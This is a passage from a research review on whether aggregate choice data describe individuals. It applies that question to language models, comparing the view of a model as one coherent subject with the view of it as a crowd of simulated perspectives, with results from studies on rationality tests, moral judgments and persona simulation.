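The consistent people in the right-hand column may waver too, provided that they waver only because options are close in value. Si shows that with up to six options, a population of such people can produce the same shares as a population with fixed rankings. With seven or more, the people who waver can produce some shares that fixed rankings can't. For example, fixed rankings can't reproduce the shares of a person who is almost equally likely to choose either of two options one or two places apart on their scale, but almost never picks the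 worse of two that are three or more places apart. To match the near-even splits, a population with fixed rankings would have to disagree about neighbouring options while agreeing about distant ones, and with seven options there aren't enough consistent rankings that do both.

### Si's test on snacks and images

Si checked every set of three, four and five options in two experiments, Clithero's and one that Prashnani and colleagues published in 2018. In the second, people saw an original image and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version that looked more like the original. That experiment used 40 originals with 15 distortions each, and collected 40 answers to each of 4,800 questions.

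| | Snacks | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of three options | 680 | 22,400 |
| – violate strong stochastic transitivity | 41.8% | 29.8% |
| – violate weak stochastic transitivity | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| – can't come from consistent people who differ | 0% | 0.1% |
| Sets of five options | 6,188 | 174,720 |
| – violate strong stochastic transitivity | 99.0% | 92.6% |
| – violate weak stochastic transitivity | 26.4% | 7.3% |
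| – can't come from consistent people who differ | 0% | 0.7% |

Differences between people can explain all of the snack data and nearly all of the image data. To check whether the remaining failures were due to chance, Si picked out the sets that failed in one half of the image data and tested them again on the other half. At the usual 5 per cent level, one set of three and 66 sets of five failed again.

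The explanation that consistent people differ fits the real data better than the explanation that one person finds some pairs harder, even though it is the stricter of the two. To test whether it fits well simply because it fits almost anything, Si calculated how often each explanation would fit shares drawn at random. For sets of five, consistent people who differ could account for 4.8 per cent of random shares, and one person who finds some pairs harder could account for 11.7 per cent.

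The rates for strong stochastic transitivity probably overstate the problem, particularly for the snacks. With only 31 volunteers, a share near one half has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so some sets will fail by chance even if everyone has the same tastes.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the volunteers were consistent, since inconsistent people whose errors cancel can produce the same totals. Clithero got more direct evidence by asking the same 31 people, ten times for each snack, whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. For both Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of those always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. Some volunteers may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, but these results would be hard to explain if all 31 had the same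 tastes and merely wavered.

Clithero's main task also allows a check that needs no theory about totals. Each volunteer compared every pair of snacks, so a researcher with the individual records can count how many people made circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The public image data don't allow this count because they don't record who gave which answer.

More volunteers would not have solved the problem. If 31 million people were divided in the same way as Si's four groups, the share for KitKat over Fruit Snacks would still be 0.61, with a smaller margin of error. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* (Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2021) makes this point about theories of decision-making in general. A population whose members all follow one theory can look as if it follows a rival theory, and neither replication nor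 a large sample will reveal the mistake.

### Learning curves that nobody follows

People have long mistaken group data for a description of an individual, in studies of choice and elsewhere. Psychologists often have little alternative to pooling responses because, as *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* notes, they can typically get only a few from each participant. In the 1950s, they argued about how pooling had affected their learning curves, which plot performance against practice.

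Suppose ten people are learning a task, and each scores 0 until they see the trick and 100 from then on. If one person sees it on each of ten successive days, the average rises by ten points a day, which looks like gradual learning even though each person learned all at once.

William Estes, in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956), argued that any average curve could have come from an endless variety of individual curves, so psychologists can't infer how individuals learn from its shape alone. He still thought averages were useful. Averaging preserves some shapes. If everyone improves along a straight line, for example, the average is also a straight line, even if people improve at different speeds. For other shapes, Estes recommended assuming a theory of how individuals learn, calculating the average curve it implies, and comparing that curve with the data. A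 mismatch is evidence against the theory, but a match doesn't rule out other theories. Si's test also starts from an assumption about individuals and works out which totals they could produce.

Averaging can change the shape of a learning curve even when everyone learns smoothly. Suppose two people each start with 100 errors a day, and one person's errors fall by 50 per cent each day while the other's fall by 10 per cent. Their average falls from 100 to 70, then to 53 and then to about 43, which are drops of 30, 24 and 19 per cent. Learning seems to slow down, although each person improves at a constant rate. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes a simulation study in which R. B. Anderson found that averaging turned many kinds of individual curve into something close to a power function, on which progress slows in this way. Psychologists had long treated the power function as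 a law of practice.

Sudden learners also appear in real data. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* reports a study of four practice tasks in which the power law fitted the group averages very well. But a smooth curve was the best fit for only 14 to 22 per cent of individual participants, and the rest improved partly in steps.

Estes returned to the problem almost fifty years later in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005), which treats the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off. Fitting a theory to individuals has its own risks, because one person's answers are often few and noisy, and a flexible theory can fit the noise.

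### Worry and low mood

In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured the gap between groups and individuals in six existing datasets. One dataset covered 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression. The participants rated their mood, worry, fear and other experiences from 0 to 100 four times a day for about a month.

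The researchers calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things rise and fall together, both across people at a given moment and within each person over time. Across people, the correlation between depressed mood and worry averaged 0.71, so people who felt low also tended to worry. Within individuals, it averaged only 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. For fear and avoiding activities, the average was 0.46 across people and 0.23 within them. Part of this gap may arise because the sample included both patients and healthy volunteers. Combining these groups creates large, lasting differences in how low and how worried people are, which raises the correlation across people without affecting how any one person's mood and worry change over time.

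In four of the nine comparisons, all of them between positive and negative feelings, the average correlation within people nearly matched the one across people, but the group figure was still a poor guide to any particular person. The fourfold difference that *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* cites is the largest of nine ratios that Fisher and colleagues calculated, and the smallest was 2.1. Each ratio compares how much correlations varied from person to person with how much the group's correlation varied from moment to moment. The ratios are less dramatic than they sound, because the group correlations came from the same people each time and would be expected to vary little. The range from −0.11 to 0.89 doesn't depend on that comparison.

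Choice experiments have the same problem. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes a study by Liew and colleagues, who clustered participants by their pattern of choices and found that no cluster resembled the average pattern. The risk grows when a theory combines several typical findings. If 60 per cent of people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and 60 per cent avoid risk, as few as 20 per cent may do both. In Condorcet's example, two-thirds of the group give the typical answer to each question, but nobody gives all three. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, liken much research on decisions to the Linda problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

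Pooling one person's answers to different kinds of questions can also make that person look inconsistent. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) defend their finding that people violated weak stochastic transitivity in a perceptual task. Critics had argued that the violations appeared only because the analysis combined different types of trial. The researchers reject this and present further evidence.

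### Errors in both directions

The direction of the error depends on how people differ. Condorcet's shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 can come from a group in which everyone is consistent or from one in which nobody is. The second case can occur when two-thirds of the members prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other third prefer the reverse. If the group is split evenly between these two patterns, all three shares are 1/2, which satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity.

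Pooled human data can therefore overstate or understate how inconsistent people are, which matters when a researcher compares them with a language model. Suppose she asks each volunteer only one question about M&M's, Fruit Snacks and Reese's, and gets the same shares as Clithero. A model that always ranks the three snacks in the same order will then look more coherent than the volunteers, even if each of them also has a fixed ranking. If instead the volunteers' choices form circles in opposite directions that cancel out, their pooled shares will look coherent. A model that sometimes chooses in a circle may then look less coherent than the volunteers, even though they always choose in a circle.

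## The view that a model is one subject

A hospital that adopts a language model adopts one product. Every conversation, on any server, uses the same weights, the billions of numbers that the model acquired in training. The developer has also trained the model to answer as one assistant, with much the same manner and opinions for every user. If the assistant recommends an operation to one patient and advises an identical patient against it, the hospital will conclude that the assistant contradicts itself, like a doctor who gives different advice on Monday and on Tuesday, even though the two answers came from different random seeds.

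Andrews points out that coherence tests check a set of answers "attributed to a single agent", and the model is the obvious candidate for that agent. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) raises the question of a language model's identity. One answer it gives is that the model is a single representative agent whose answers correspond to the most common human response. On this view, differences between the model's answers count as variation within one subject.

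### Seeds as repeated trials

A psychologist can test how steady someone's judgement is by asking the same question again. Researchers do much the same when they sample a second answer from a model. If the model is one subject, a hundred answers sampled with different seeds are a hundred trials with the same participant.

Some recent results fit this view well. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a model rated someone's ability after reading sentences with "only" or "even". The model's repeated ratings varied much less than different people's ratings. They also stayed nearly the same when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 2, with 20 answers per item at each setting. The paper concludes that runs of one model vary around one fixed judgement, whereas people differ because they interpret the sentences differently.

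*CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, measured how much each model's repeated answers to the same item varied at temperature 1. The spread was 10 per cent of that between different people's answers for Claude Opus, 14 per cent for Gemma 4, 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72 per cent for GPT-5.2. If each repeated answer stood for a different person, all four figures should be near 100 per cent.

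Separate answers from a model have one advantage over repeated trials with a person, who may get bored or remember earlier answers and repeat them, because a model starts every new conversation from the same state. But this also means that a new seed changes only the random draw, whereas a person who answers again a week later is in a different mood and has had other conversations. Consistent answers across seeds therefore do not show that the model's answers would stay consistent if anything else changed.

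### Budget choices, one run at a time

In their experiment on GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues scored each run of the model as they scored each person, then tested whether the average for the runs differed from the average for the people in each domain. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, but later researchers have reused the experiment's design.

| | Risk | Time | Self and other | Food |
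|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: runs (of 100) with no violation of GARP | 95 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5: average CCEI | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People: average CCEI | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5: average CCEI with prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5: average CCEI with 11 fixed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Luck cannot explain the high scores in the second row. Chen and colleagues simulated respondents who divided their points at random, like Becker's impulsive households, and 99.9 per cent of them violated GARP. If GPT-3.5 is one subject, though, its 100 runs are 100 sessions with a single participant rather than one session with each of 100 participants. They show that this participant reliably scored higher than the average American in the sample.

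The researchers also pooled the runs and estimated a utility function for each domain, with one parameter for the weight on the first good and another, ρ, for how readily the respondent swaps one good for the other. For GPT-3.5, the weight was between 0.50 and 0.52 in all four domains, and ρ was between 0.46 and 0.52. The estimates for people ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 for the weight and from 0.33 to 0.98 for ρ. GPT-3.5's estimated preferences between meat and tomatoes were therefore almost the same as those between money now and money later.

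A respondent whose weight and ρ are both one half maximises √x + √y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. To do that, the respondent divides the points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, for example, 75 points go on meat and 25 on tomatoes. Anyone who follows this rule gets a perfect CCEI, even with no preference about the foods themselves. The estimates show that a very simple rule could have given GPT-3.5 a score close to 1, though they do not prove that it worked this way.

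The last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with a subject who has stable tastes. Chen and colleagues changed how the prompt stated prices, from the original "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". This leaves every budget unchanged, but GPT-3.5's scores fell in every domain. They also fell when the model had to pick one of 11 allocations. People's scores also dropped under both changes, but by less.

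In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk task and the self-and-other task with four newer models, again in 100 runs of 25 choices. In their standard version, the model answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers. They also tried putting all 25 questions into a single prompt, and replacing the free choice with 21 fixed options. The table gives the average CCEIs alongside Chen and colleagues' human averages.

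| | Risk: standard | Risk: single prompt | Risk: fixed options | Self and other: standard | Self and other: single prompt | Self and other: fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
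| People | 0.980 | | | 0.967 | | |

The two larger models score almost perfectly in every version. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B matches the human average for risk when it answers one question at a time, but falls far below it when it gets all the questions at once. A researcher who had tried only one version would have drawn a confident conclusion about Qwen without seeing that the result depends on how the questions are presented.

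Wang and colleagues also compared whole distributions of scores. They repeatedly drew one CCEI from a model's runs and one from the human sample, and calculated which of the two was more likely to come from a person. For all four models, the model's score was at least as likely as the human score to come from a person in more than half of the draws. If many people have a perfect score of 1, this result is less surprising, because a model that always scores 1 will always look typical.

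In a second experiment, the same models played games such as dividing money with a stranger, and the amount of variation between runs differed greatly by model. On a common scale, the standard deviation was 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.110 for Qwen and 0.218 for Llama, against 0.231 across people. GPT-4o gave away exactly half the money in all 100 runs, so it is easy to regard as one participant with a fixed habit. Llama's runs varied almost as much as different people do, and it would be very unusual for one person's choices to vary that much between sessions. Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating language models in general as counterparts to "representative individuals".

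### One set of moral answers per model

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) treated each of 39 models as one respondent and collected one long set of answers from each. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives.

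Ratings do not have prices, so Seror's questionnaire used constraints in place of budgets. Each model answered freely in the first of 161 rounds. In each of the other 160, it chose among 100 sets of five ratings that all met the same constraint. For example, twice the first rating plus the other four might have to equal 12, which allows both 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, 1, 1, 1, 1. To agree more strongly with the first statement, a model then had to agree less with others. Different rounds gave extra weight to different ratings, and some rounds counted down from 5 instead of up from 0. A model's choices could therefore contradict one another in the same way as a shopper's purchases, and Seror could compute a CCEI for each model.

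To judge these scores, Seror generated 1,000 random sets of choices from the menus each model had seen. A model passed at the 5 per cent level if no more than 5 per cent of the random sets scored as high as it did. Seven of the 39 models passed at that level, and two of those also passed at the 1 per cent level.

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two should have passed at the 5 per cent level. Seven passed, which is clearly more, but one or two of them may still have been lucky. The seven include Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, and a version of GPT-4. A pass means only that a model did better than chance, and Seror notes that even these models' answers contain contradictions.

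A model could fail for several reasons. Some models chose "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to choosing at random because the options were in random order. One Mistral model's output described its answer as "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences". Other models may have had preferences but struggled to compare 100 strings of five digits. Seror ran the 161 rounds once per model, with the same wording throughout, so the results do not show whether a second run would have revealed the same preferences.

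### From forced choices to one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) went further in *Utility Engineering*. They worked with 23 models and assigned numerical values to everything they asked each one about.

1. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth.
2. They showed the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and required a single letter as the answer.
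3. They asked each question ten times at temperature 1, swapped the two outcomes, and asked ten more times. They merged the answers into one choice share for the pair.
4. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection and then added pairs that looked close in value and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.
5. They fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ².
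6. They checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the majority answer for pairs that they had held back.

The Thurstonian model treats every answer as a comparison of two random draws, one from each outcome's range of utilities. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and equals 1/2 at zero. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

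Mazeika and colleagues score coherence after the third step has averaged away the differences between seeds and between the two orders of the options. For example, when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option came first. These answers contradict each other, but averaging them gives each option a share of one half, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference.

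Mazeika and colleagues have evidence for this reading. When they raised the sum to $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. It seems to have defaulted to "A" only when the two options were close in value. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out answers for many models. But a model that always answers "A" and one that answers at random produce the same averaged shares, so a high coherence score does not mean that the individual answers agree.

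This method measures aggregate coherence, although Mazeika and colleagues interpret the result as the utility function of one agent. A good fit rules out some crowds, such as Condorcet's three camps, because the fitted probabilities always satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But a crowd with different tastes can still fit well. The 31 snack volunteers' shares for KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks fit a Thurstonian model well, as long as Fruit Snacks have a very large variance. The method would then give the volunteers a single utility function, in which the value of Fruit Snacks fluctuates widely.

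The case for one subject is stronger when nearly all of a model's answers to a question agree, since a divided crowd would give more varied answers. Mazeika and colleagues report that this decisiveness, like coherence in general, increases with model scale.

"Utility Engineering" tested whether the fitted utilities depended on how the questions were presented. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions in the middle of long software tasks. The average utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which shows that the overall order of the 500 outcomes was stable. Many answers on pairs of similar value could still have changed.

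### When the labels decide

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, present a serious problem for attributing preferences to a model. They re-examined an earlier study of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each dilemma, a model had to choose the better of two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", each of which spared one group and killed another. Oh and Demberg first reproduced the earlier results for LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, which appeared to favour larger groups over smaller ones and old people over young. When they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's preferences reversed.

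The model had been responding to the labels. With the new labels, it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Its earlier choices had looked like a moral outlook because the dilemmas were unbalanced. Case 1 spared the larger group three times as often as Case 2 did, so a tendency to choose Case 1 looked like a preference for saving more lives, and a tendency to choose Case 2 looked like the opposite.

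Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and gave four models 16 versions of each prompt. The versions differed in labels, order, separators or phrasing (for example, "Can you respond with one word only?" instead of "Respond with one word only"). LLaMa2-7B-chat never gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a dilemma. Mistral-7B did so for 0.01 per cent of the dilemmas, LLaMa3-8B for 1.28 per cent and LLaMa3.1-70B for 12.61 per cent.

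A respondent who gave their usual answer 88 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, would meet the standard of sixteen matching answers for only about 13 per cent of dilemmas. Oh and Demberg also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so chance rather than the wording may have caused some of the changes.

Their results for dilemmas that varied a single feature are more informative. They compared three versions at a time and counted a dilemma as flipped unless all three answers agreed, so coin tosses would flip 75 per cent of dilemmas. For LLaMa3.1-70B, the average flip rate was 16 per cent when the choice was between humans and pets, 22 per cent when it was between more and fewer lives, and 70 per cent when it was between men and women. The model's answers were fairly steady on species and numbers, but on gender they were almost as unsteady as coin tosses. If the model is one subject,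 it has a few preferences, and its other answers depend on how the dilemma is presented.

Mazeika and colleagues could say something similar about LLaMa2-7B-chat. Averaged over both orders, its habit of answering "(B)" would produce an even split in each comparison, and they would conclude that it was indifferent. On that reading, relabelling did not reverse any real preferences, because the model had hardly any. This would defend averaging, but they would have to concede Oh and Demberg's main point, that the earlier study had found preferences that did not exist.

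*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes two kinds of reliability. Test–retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same respondent takes the same test again. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores on versions of a test that mean the same thing. Rerunning a model with new seeds checks only test–retest reliability, and a model can do very well on that while doing badly on parallel forms. LLaMa2-7B-chat would have looked consistent to a researcher who used only the "(A)" and "(B)" labels.

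### Whether people are sensitive in the same way

People also respond to wording, and nobody concludes from this that a person is not one subject. Chen and colleagues' volunteers became less coherent when the prices were reversed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' changes of judgment are concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and that a model's consistency across three identical runs predicts how often rewording changes its answer. One would expect the same of people, who are easier to sway on questions they find difficult.

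Some changes of wording also give a respondent a reason to answer differently. In the same study, the answers to 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Readers may reasonably infer something from who is telling a story, whereas the letter "B" has no bearing on the value of a life.

The evidence so far suggests that models and people are sensitive to different things. Oh and Demberg cite research in which typos and scrambled letters, which people cope with easily, changed models' survey answers. Conversely, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models do not react as people do to small rewordings that alter the meaning. Models and people can also share a bias but differ in its size. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*,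 Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found larger biases in models than in people.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared how context affects the moral judgments of models and people. They added one of three details to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule: the benefits of breaking it, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected. Most of the 22 models shifted furthest towards breaking the rule when the benefits were added. People shifted by 8 percentage points with the benefits, 11 with the vivid description, and 12 with the close relationship.

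They also checked whether people and models shifted on the same dilemmas. For the best-matched model from each of six providers, they correlated the model's shifts with people's shifts for each kind of detail. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and only 3 of the 18 correlations exceeded that.

Sauter and Schirmer pooled the answers of 132 volunteers into a single "survey respondent" to make people comparable with a model. Each volunteer saw only one version of each dilemma, so the study did not measure how much any individual shifted between versions. A net shift of 12 points could mean that 12 per cent of people would change their answer, or that 30 per cent would change it in one direction and 18 per cent in the other. If a model is one subject, the relevant comparison is with individuals, which requires each person to answer several versions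 of the same dilemma.

They would also have to answer the same version more than once. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) uses part of this design. It asked people and models each of a language's 42 questions three times, and scored each participant's stability separately. A researcher who added reworded versions could subtract the changes that occur without rewording. Suppose a volunteer changes 20 per cent of their answers when the question stays the same and 23 per cent when the labels change, while a model changes 1 per cent and 40 per cent. The labels then account for about 3 percentage points of the volunteer's inconsistency and 39 of the model's.

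The researcher could repeat this for typos, labels, point of view and personal relationships, and draw up a profile for each participant showing which changes matter, on which questions and in which direction. If the model's profile differs from people's profiles by no more than people's profiles differ from one another, the model is sensitive to wording in the way that a person is.

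## The view that a model is a crowd

A change of wording may alter a model's answers because it leads the model to write as a different speaker. Developers train language models on text by a great many people, who often disagree, and how a passage continues depends partly on who is writing it. "As a lifelong union member, I think the strike" and "As the owner of a small factory, I think the strike" usually continue differently, and a model that predicts both continuations well can also write both. On this view, a model has many sets of opinions, and the prompt determines which set appears in the answer.

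On this view, two opposite answers would not make the model incoherent, just as two voters who disagree about a tax do not make the electorate incoherent. Even a circle in the pooled answers might not be a sign of incoherence, since Condorcet's three camps produce one although each camp is consistent.

The members of a crowd differ from one another in lasting ways, so varied answers alone do not establish that a model is a crowd. If it is one, the people it simulates should differ about as much as real people do.

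### Backstories from real voters

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They turned the details of participants in American surveys, such as race, gender, age, ideology and party, into short first-person backstories. GPT-3 then continued each backstory as that person. The researchers call the result a silicon sample, with one simulated subject for each real one.

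The backstories correct for the fact that the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. Let P(V | B) be the probability that someone with backstory B votes Republican, and P(B) the share of people who have that backstory. The overall Republican share is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B),

where the sum runs over all backstories. Say that 30 per cent of young people and 60 per cent of old people vote Republican, and that young people wrote 70 per cent of the training text but make up only 40 per cent of voters. Left to itself, the model would put the Republican share at 39 per cent. With backstories in the right proportions, it would give the correct figure of 48 per cent.

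In the first of three studies, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Readers thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the lists by people and 61.2 per cent of those by GPT-3. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

In the second study, GPT-3 completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for..." and its equivalents for two other elections, using backstories from the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey.

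| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share among survey respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share according to GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3's vote matches the real person's: everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| – strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| – independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Much of the agreement came from the backstories, which included party and ideology. Strong Democrats nearly always vote for the Democratic candidate, so their votes are easy to predict. For independents, GPT-3 did little better than chance, though Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also expect independents to be hard to predict. To compute the matches, they counted any probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote, so simulated subjects at 0.55 and 0.95 both counted as Republican votes. This hides how much each simulated subject's vote would have varied.

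The third study gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. The study then measured how strongly the answers to different questions were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values for GPT-3 differed from the human ones by −0.026 on average. Positive and negative differences can cancel in such an average, but associations that were strong among people were mostly strong in GPT-3's answers too.

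Argyle and colleagues do not claim that GPT-3 can simulate a specific individual, and their third study could not have supported that claim. Eleven of the twelve answers in each profile came from a real person, so most of the profile's coherence came from that person. The study did not test whether a simulated voter would answer all twelve questions coherently.

### Values that shift with the music

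Argyle and colleagues chose details that ought to change someone's answers. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, changed details that ought not to. They gave an early version of ChatGPT two questionnaires, one on ten personal values, such as achievement and benevolence, and one on six cultural values, such as individualism. They varied the context in three ways:

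- a short conversation beforehand about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke;
- the format of the question, which looked like a chat, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX;
- the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six kinds of music.

The topic of conversation and the format each shifted all 16 values by a statistically significant amount, and the music shifted 13. ChatGPT's answers were more indulgent after a joke than after a grammar correction, and less benevolent in C++ than in a chat. Kovač and colleagues report that the shifts were often much larger than the changes psychologists have measured in people over eight years of early adulthood.

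They describe a model as a "superposition of perspectives" and conclude that it is not like an individual. Each prompt brings out one of the perspectives. They distinguish this from a population of characters, because a perspective need not belong to a person. A machine-written log file has a perspective, and so does a program with thousands of authors. Their results fit this broader idea better than a literal crowd, since it is hard to say which members of a human population would answer when a question is in C++.

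The same results make the crowd hard to sample. A pollster knows roughly how likely each kind of person is to be in a survey. But if a paragraph about jazz changes which members of the crowd answer, a researcher who uses one fixed prompt does not know which members she has sampled.

Kovač and colleagues also tried to elicit particular perspectives by telling 16 models to answer as someone with a given value or trait. They scored each model by how far its average on the targeted values exceeded its average on the others, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score was 0.68 for personal values but only 0.28 for cultural values, and several older or smaller models scored close to zero. How many different people a model can play therefore depends on the model and the topic.

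### A thousand names and one melting point

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated groups of participants in famous experiments. They distinguished the simulated participants only by name, combining "Mr" or "Ms" with 500 surnames from five racial groups.

One experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. The largest model in this experiment accepted offers about as often as people do. Its simulated players also differed from one another consistently. If a pair of player names was likely to produce agreement on a $2 offer, it was also likely to do so at $3, and the correlations among offers from $1 to $4 were above 0.9.

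A crowd needs lasting differences of this kind, but these were largely between men and women. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20 per cent of the time. Human experiments have often found gender differences in this game, but not always the same ones, so the model may have exaggerated a stereotype.

The simulation's results also resembled those of Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give someone electric shocks. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40.

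The last experiment concerned the wisdom of crowds. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses covered a range of 74 pounds, but the median was only nine pounds off. Aher and colleagues asked their simulated people ten general-knowledge questions. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer was exactly right and the middle half of the answers were identical. Most of the simulated people, for example, gave the correct melting point of aluminium, 660 °C.

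Aher and colleagues suspect that training for truthfulness caused this, because the earlier models did not show it. The group's answer was correct, but it did not come from combining different guesses. Only independent errors cancel, so if the shared answer had been wrong, asking more simulated people would not have helped.

### Averages without the spread

The spread of answers also shrinks on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, contrast Argyle and colleagues' results with a 2024 study in which researchers gave ChatGPT the profiles of people from the same election survey. The simulated respondents rated political parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, their ratings were close to those of real respondents, but they varied much less.

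The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other had a standard deviation of 31 points among real partisans and 16 among simulated ones. A political scientist who used the simulated figures to plan a survey on whether that gap had grown would conclude that she needed 33 partisans, when she would need nearly ten times as many. The simulated relationships between answers and personal characteristics were also unreliable. Of the statistical effects in the simulated data, 48 per cent differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these were in the opposite direction.

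Personas can lose variation because everyone who shares a profile gives roughly the same answer. Suppose two equally large parties give some group average ratings of 20 and 80, with a standard deviation of 20 inside each party. The standard deviation of the whole population is 36. If every simulated member gives their party's average, the overall figure falls only to 30, even though all the variation inside each party is gone. If the model also exaggerates the difference between the parties, with averages of 15 and 85, the overall figure is 35, close to the true 36. The 2024 study found exaggeration of this sort, especially among simulated Democrats. Matching the overall spread is therefore a lenient test, because a model can come close without reproducing any of the disagreement within parties.

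Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. Fourteen compared the results with human or other real data. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variation, and seven of those nine found that the models varied less than people. One example is a game in which players choose a number and try to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average choice. GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, which are also the most popular choices among people, but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. Wu and colleagues attribute the reduced variation to training on text prediction, which favours common expressions over rare ones and so produces what they call an "average persona".

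A model may still be able to describe how much people vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) studied models with extra training in following instructions. In one example, a model correctly stated that opinion on a question was split 70 to 30, but when the researchers asked it that question repeatedly, its answers did not reproduce the split. Having the model reason step by step before each answer did not solve the problem. Training on the writing of millions of people can evidently enable a model to describe how their opinions vary without making its own answers vary in the same way.

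### Noise and disagreement

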